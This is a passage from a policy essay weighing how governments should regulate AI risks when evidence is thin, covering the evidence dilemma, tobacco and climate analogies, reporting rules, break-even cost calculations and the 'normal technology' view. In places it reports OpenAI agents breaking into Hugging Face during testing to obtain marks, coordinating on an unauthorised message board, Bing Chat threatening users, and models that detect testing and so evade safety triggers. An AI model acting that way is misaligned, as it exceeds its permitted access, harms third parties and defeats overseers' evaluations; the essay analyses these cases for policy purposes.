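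A bill against discrimination that lost its place on the legislative agenda to a bill on frontier models would be clear evidence of displacement. But displacement can leave no record, for example when an overworked adviser never drafts a bill. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that bodies such as the European Commission's AI Office must divide limited resources among risks, and that overestimating the risk of losing control could draw attention away from more measurable harms. Regulators' staff would be easier to count than bills that were never drafted, so researchers could find out how many people at such an office work on loss of control, how many work on the more measurable harms, and how those numbers have changed.

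People who reject the distraction argument often say that worries about AI reinforce one another. Narayanan thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have benefited from each other since Biden's order, although they generally won't work together. Some measures serve both. DAIR agreed with the pause letter on watermarks to identify synthetic media, and whistleblower protection helps employees who have seen a dangerous model as much as those who have seen a discriminatory one. The 0.18-point rise in Hoes and Gilardi's first study also fits this view, though their third study did not clearly confirm the rise.

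Other measures help with only one kind of harm. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased material from training data, which may do nothing about a system that pursues the wrong goals. Conversely, a program that unfairly rejects a job applicant may be far too small to reach a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a law on frontier models would not help her unless legislators also found time for a law on hiring.

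## How to make policy when the evidence is thin

Someone who wants a law on hiring software can point to applicants the software has already rejected unfairly. Nobody can point to an AI system that people have permanently lost control of, and by the time anyone could, a law would come too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to the danger.

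Governments at the Bletchley Park summit started the series. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which makes no policy recommendations. The 2025 edition described the dilemma a little differently. In a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote in their report for California, it warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could "even make mitigation impossible". In the 2026 edition, acting early can do harm and waiting leaves society "vulnerable", so the two risks look more evenly matched.

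Evidence is slow to arrive partly for scientific reasons. Developers can't yet explain reliably why a model gives a particular answer, and laboratory tests often fail to predict how it will behave with real users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly on standard tests to more reliable models. Companies also leave a good deal unpublished, including what data they used and what went wrong during development. Major laws usually take years to pass, while the best models improve from month to month.

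The evidence can also change suddenly. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025 and judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape everyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Five months after their report appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The judgement may still be right, since OpenAI was able to stop the agents, but a legislator who read the report in June had no comparable case to consider.

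### "If" and "then"

Philosophers of technology had a similar argument about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of billionths of a metre. Enthusiasts predicted implants that would expand the mind, and even immortality, and ethicists debated whether to allow them. Nordmann (*If and Then*, 2007) complained that both sides were treating a remote possibility as if it were already real.

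In his account, the mistake happens within a single sentence. The "if" half introduces a technology that might be possible, and the "then" half states a consequence that needs attention now. By the end, the speaker has forgotten that the technology is only a possibility. We can fairly ask whether withholding a cure for ageing would amount to murder if one existed, but it isn't fair to tell people who doubt the research today that they are complicit in murder. Andreessen comes close to this when he accuses people who would slow AI down of murder.

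Nordmann makes two objections that apply to warnings as much as to promises. He argues that ethical concern is scarce, so concern about incredible futures leaves less for what is happening now. He also argues that "if and then" reasoning reverses the burden of proof, because sceptics have to show that something won't happen. One of his examples comes from Bostrom, who wrote that it was at least as unwarranted to assume that artificial intelligence was impossible or thousands of years away as to assume the opposite. Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that a lack of certainty doesn't make two outcomes equally likely, and that by Bostrom's reasoning anything nobody can rule out deserves consideration.

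Bostrom's advice has held up well, since AI now passes professional examinations in law and medicine. Other predictions of the time have fared worse. Campaigners wanted societies to prepare for global abundance in case molecular manufacturing, which would build products from individual molecules, arrived within 20 to 50 years. Nearly 20 years later, there is little sign of it. A government that had prepared for both would have wasted its effort on molecular manufacturing, and it could not have predicted this from the form of the two arguments.

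Nordmann recommends looking at the present. He contrasts nanotechnology with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. By that standard, AI agents that break into other people's computers are now a proper subject for policy, but extinction isn't yet, because it depends on abilities nobody has observed.

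However, people who apply his standard can be slow to recognise progress. In 2002, brain implants let paralysed people transmit 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 the rate was 40 bits, or about five letters. Participants at a workshop extrapolated that users might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020, a forecast he mocked. Users didn't reach that speed, but by 2023 researchers had built implants that let paralysed people communicate at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The forecast would still have been a better guide to research policy than assuming that little would change.

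### How much proof to ask for

People who want a high standard of proof have practical reasons too. A rule against the wrong danger takes up officials' time, and large companies can absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones. Such a rule can also suppress something useful. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, because criminals might use encryption to hide. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

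In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Bommasani and Narayanan, called for evidence-based AI policy. They wrote that the risks addressed by "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote them alongside politicians and investors who have made similar demands, including Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who said there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". Critics of extinction forecasts demand more proof of existential risk, but the same demand can also hold up a law on biased software, even though researchers have documented the bias.

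In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues count as evidence computer modelling, historical comparisons and tests in which people try to make a system fail, as well as harm that has already occurred. They observe that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. Physicists could predict this because they had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, but there is no comparable theory of when an AI system will escape control. Under the broader definition, officials can consider a simulation of such an escape, but they still have to decide how far to trust it.

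Bommasani and colleagues also advise officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what earlier technology already made possible. This works well for a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, because a search engine might explain it too. It helps less with autonomous agents, because no search engine has ever broken into a company's computers by itself, which leaves little earlier risk to compare against.

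By 2025, people calling for evidence were partly calling for rules that would produce it. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), an article by twenty researchers in *Science*, argues that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should look for ways to get evidence faster. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments should help scientists reach a consensus, including about what they don't know. Narayanan is one of the twenty, but in *AI as Normal Technology* he and Kapoor call consensus among experts on AI risks "unlikely", because the two camps have different worldviews and data probably won't settle that difference. Experts might still be able to agree on a list of what they don't know. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor disagree about what governments should do, but all three helped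 write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

### The lesson of tobacco

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that demands proof before acting will find proof harder to get. Their main evidence comes from past debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies paid for biased science and insisted that it was too early to regulate.

The California report gives details. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, including a 1954 study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public the companies stressed uncertainty. American cigarette packets carried no warning until 1966, and that warning said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Energy companies did much the same. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63% to 83%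 accuracy, but the company described such projections as speculative.

Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subject blanked out and ask readers to guess who said what, to show how familiar the rhetoric is. The quotations come from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress against California's SB 1047. They sound alike, but people would use the same words to ask for evidence of an imaginary danger, so we can't tell from the resemblance whether the danger from AI is real. Anyone who draws lessons only from warnings that turned out to be right will also conclude that warnings are usually right.

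The tobacco comparison is weakest where the harm has not yet happened. In 1954 researchers could compare deaths among smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can do this for a loss of control over AI. Climate change and ozone depletion are closer comparisons, because scientists predicted damage before they detected it, and the prediction led others to look for it. But those scientists could measure the gases and calculate their effects from known physics and chemistry, whereas no equation connects a model's size with its chance of escaping control. History therefore gives good support for looking for evidence early, but much less for taking drastic action before any is found. AI companies also talk openly about catastrophe, while tobacco companies denied the danger. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't mean to suggest that the two industries have the same motives.

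The comparison holds up better when it comes to who has the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. The company fixed the problem but never publicly explained what caused it. OpenAI was more open about the Hugging Face attack, but it still set the terms on which outsiders could investigate.

A record without disasters can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that these successes helped engineers to discount safety warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety. Even if each launch had a 28% chance of failing, nine in a row would succeed about one time in twenty. The lack of a catastrophe from powerful AI agents so far is similarly weak evidence, because they have been in use for such a short time.

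Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen researchers who called for evidence-based policy in a 2024 article had ties to companies that the article didn't list, among them Meta's vice president for AI research. Casper and colleagues were right to want disclosure. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument, but the case for a high standard of proof would be the same if researchers without such ties had made it.

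### Rules that produce evidence

The most useful idea in Casper and colleagues' paper is a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition labels. A lack of evidence is a reason to introduce process rules, even when it is also a good reason to postpone substantive ones.

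They list 15 goals for regulation of this kind. Developers would register their most capable systems with the government, even systems they don't plan to release. They would assess the risks, have outsiders do the same, and report on how people use the product once it is on sale. They would record how much computing power they use and whether they have a procedure for shutting a system down. The law would protect whistleblowers and require prompt reports of serious incidents.

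These documentation requirements are meant to change companies' behaviour. Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues want the law to require the documents and to let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors, which would make a company that had done less than the others easier to sue. In February 2025 they found that the European Union met nine of the 15 goals fully and five partly. The United States and Britain each met one, by having a government institute for AI. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined allowed the comparison in court. California and New York have since passed laws that require incident reports.

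Casper and colleagues say that requiring registration might lead some companies to do more paperwork than regulators intended, a drawback they call "practically negligible". They dismiss the drawbacks too quickly, because companies may write long, uninformative reports, and these may reassure officials. A register of large models would also make a later ban easier to enforce, so people who oppose a ban have some reason to oppose the register. Casper and colleagues reply that information leads to a ban only if legislators conclude from it that they need one, and that it would be odd to protect a democracy from facts about the products it uses.

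Companies can also report only what they notice. Until OpenAI's staff discovered their agents' message board, they would have had nothing to report. Once they found it, an incident report might have alerted outsiders before the attack on Hugging Face, provided the law treated an unauthorised message board as a serious incident. Reporting rules also can't help with a danger that gives no smaller warnings first, such as the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which the first serious failure kills everyone.

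### When a measure is worth its cost

People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree on some measures, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and that a measure costing *C* would remove a share *r* of the risk. The measure prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth its cost if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*). The numbers below are invented.

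| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Loss in a disaster | Pays if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | $100 million | 10% | $1 trillion | 0.1% |
| Reporting rule | $100 million | 10% | $1,000 trillion | 0.0001% |
| Ban | $1 trillion | 100% | $1 trillion | 100% |
| Ban | $1 trillion | 100% | $1,000 trillion | 0.1% |

The reporting rule is worth its cost if the probability of a trillion-dollar disaster is at least one in a thousand. Carlsmith's figures and the superforecasters' both imply a probability of about 10% or more by 2070. At 10%, the rule would be worth its cost even if it removed only slightly more than a thousandth of the risk, so most disagreements about how well it works don't change that conclusion.

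Someone who thinks these forecasts are worthless has another reason to support the reporting rule. Suppose there were a 1% chance that the reports would lead legislators to drop a needless ban that would have cost $1 trillion. The expected saving would be $10 billion, a hundred times what the rule costs.

The case for the ban is much more sensitive to the numbers. With a loss of $1 trillion, the ban would be worth its cost only if the probability of disaster exceeded 100%, which is impossible. With a loss of $1,000 trillion, about nine years of the world's economic output, the probability needs to be only 0.1%. The two cases differ only in the value placed on what the machine might destroy. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use, the loss is $80,000 trillion and the ban is worth its cost at a probability of about 1 in 80,000. People who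 also count everyone who might ever be born can justify a ban at almost any probability. The same reasoning could justify an enormous subsidy for AI if the imagined benefits were large enough.

The cost of the ban is just as uncertain. If the ban cost $10 trillion and a disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, the ban would be worth its cost when the probability of disaster was above 1%. The median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament (3%) would then justify the ban, but the median superforecaster's (0.38%) would not. If the ban removed only half the risk, because some developers carried on in secret, the threshold would double to 2%. If it shifted development to more reckless people, it could increase the risk, making *r* (the share of risk removed) negative, and then no probability of disaster would justify it.

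Even cheap measures add up. A government that spent $100 million on each of a thousand imagined dangers would spend $100 billion, so it needs some reason to choose among them. The break-ins of 2026 are a reason to spend money on the dangers of AI agents, and nobody ever provided a similar reason for molecular manufacturing.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the probabilities and reject cost-benefit calculations of this kind for AI. They doubt that anyone even knows whether a given restriction would raise or lower the risk. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that no one knows how to quantify the harm of breaking this principle. These objections are strong against the ban but matter less for the reporting rule, which restricts very little and which Narayanan and Kapoor support.

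### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor base their preferred policy on how they expect AI to develop. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a "normal technology" but think it can still do harm. They compare it with the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation, and they expect mass surveillance, job losses and growing inequality to matter far more than a machine that takes over.

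They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system disastrously defies its makers' intentions, a "speculative risk", and give that term an unusually precise meaning. A risk is speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the matter. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already going to either hit or miss, and more measurements resolved the doubt. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no observation now could show whether there will be one. If a risk is speculative by this definition, that is a reason to investigate it.

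Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the risk is real because organisations trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. OpenAI's pauses in training and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fit this account. The attack on Hugging Face fits it less well, because it happened during testing, before any customer had trusted the agents with anything. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected agents that pursue a single objective to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". OpenAI's agents were both ineffective and dangerous, because they attacked another company to get marks they could apparently have got without the attack.

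#### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromise between the two views is difficult because a defence against one danger can make the other worse. Governments trying to contain a superintelligence would want a few closely watched companies to control powerful AI, but if they were trying to protect people from one another, they would want to spread it widely, so that no company or state had too much power and defenders had tools as good as the attackers'. A model that anyone can download helps those defenders, but nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

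They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments would hire more technical experts, fund research on risks, set up early warning systems and help operators of important infrastructure defend it. They would also protect whistleblowers and require reports when AI causes harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies because they are useful whatever AI turns out to be. Several also appear among Casper and colleagues' 15 goals and in the California report, as one would expect from the break-even calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor put promoting open models in a separate group because it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would do it cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

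"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, its term for attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. If everyone relied on a handful of approved models, a flaw in one would affect all its users at once, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

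#### Objections and a reply

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens responds to *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor. She thinks they are "probably closer to right than wrong" that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035, but objects that the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. It might, but a technology can do that slowly and under human control, so her objection is more to the word "normal" than to the policy. A reviewer for Jotwell notes that the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation, so an industry lobbyist who cites it against such laws is misusing it.

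The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about safety. He argues that AI keeps developing dangerous abilities that its makers didn't foresee, and that this could justify "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay circulating by late May 2026. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features an intervention has, the better its justification must be.

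On hacking, they argue that defenders have coped with superhuman tools before. Programs that search software for flaws have long worked on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them, but defenders used them to find and fix the flaws first. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which also helps against terrorists who don't use AI. They accept that the transition will be rough and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. They also think testing models before release could give defenders some extra time. But open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so they think a restriction can delay the danger by a few months at most.

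The Knight First Amendment Institute published this reply before the summer's break-ins, and one part of it now looks dated. Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions on AI companies punish toolmakers for what criminals do with the tools. But OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, with no criminal involved, so a rule on how companies test their models would burden the people responsible.

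Their policy also needs a more capable government than the one they describe. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local authorities to act on warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government is bad at all of this and had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support. They conclude that it should improve. Someone who doubts that it will might reasonably prefer to regulate a few large companies, even if that policy is worse in theory.

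Resilience also has a limit, because a society can recover from a disaster only if enough of it survives. If the danger is extinction, preparation helps only by stopping the disaster while it is still small. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences such as secure infrastructure to do this, but they can't show that the defences would work against a machine more capable than any that exists.

They promise to change course if AI develops differently, but they don't say when. A government could decide this in advance by passing a restriction that takes effect only after a specific event, such as an AI agent outside a test defeating an attempt to shut it down. Some companies already make "if-then" commitments of this sort, which keep the "if" that Nordmann saw people forget. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the frameworks differ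 in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and what the company will do when a model crosses one. Legislators would also have trouble choosing a trigger. It has to come early enough for the restriction to be useful, and if it relies on laboratory tests, a model that detects it is being tested may never set it off.
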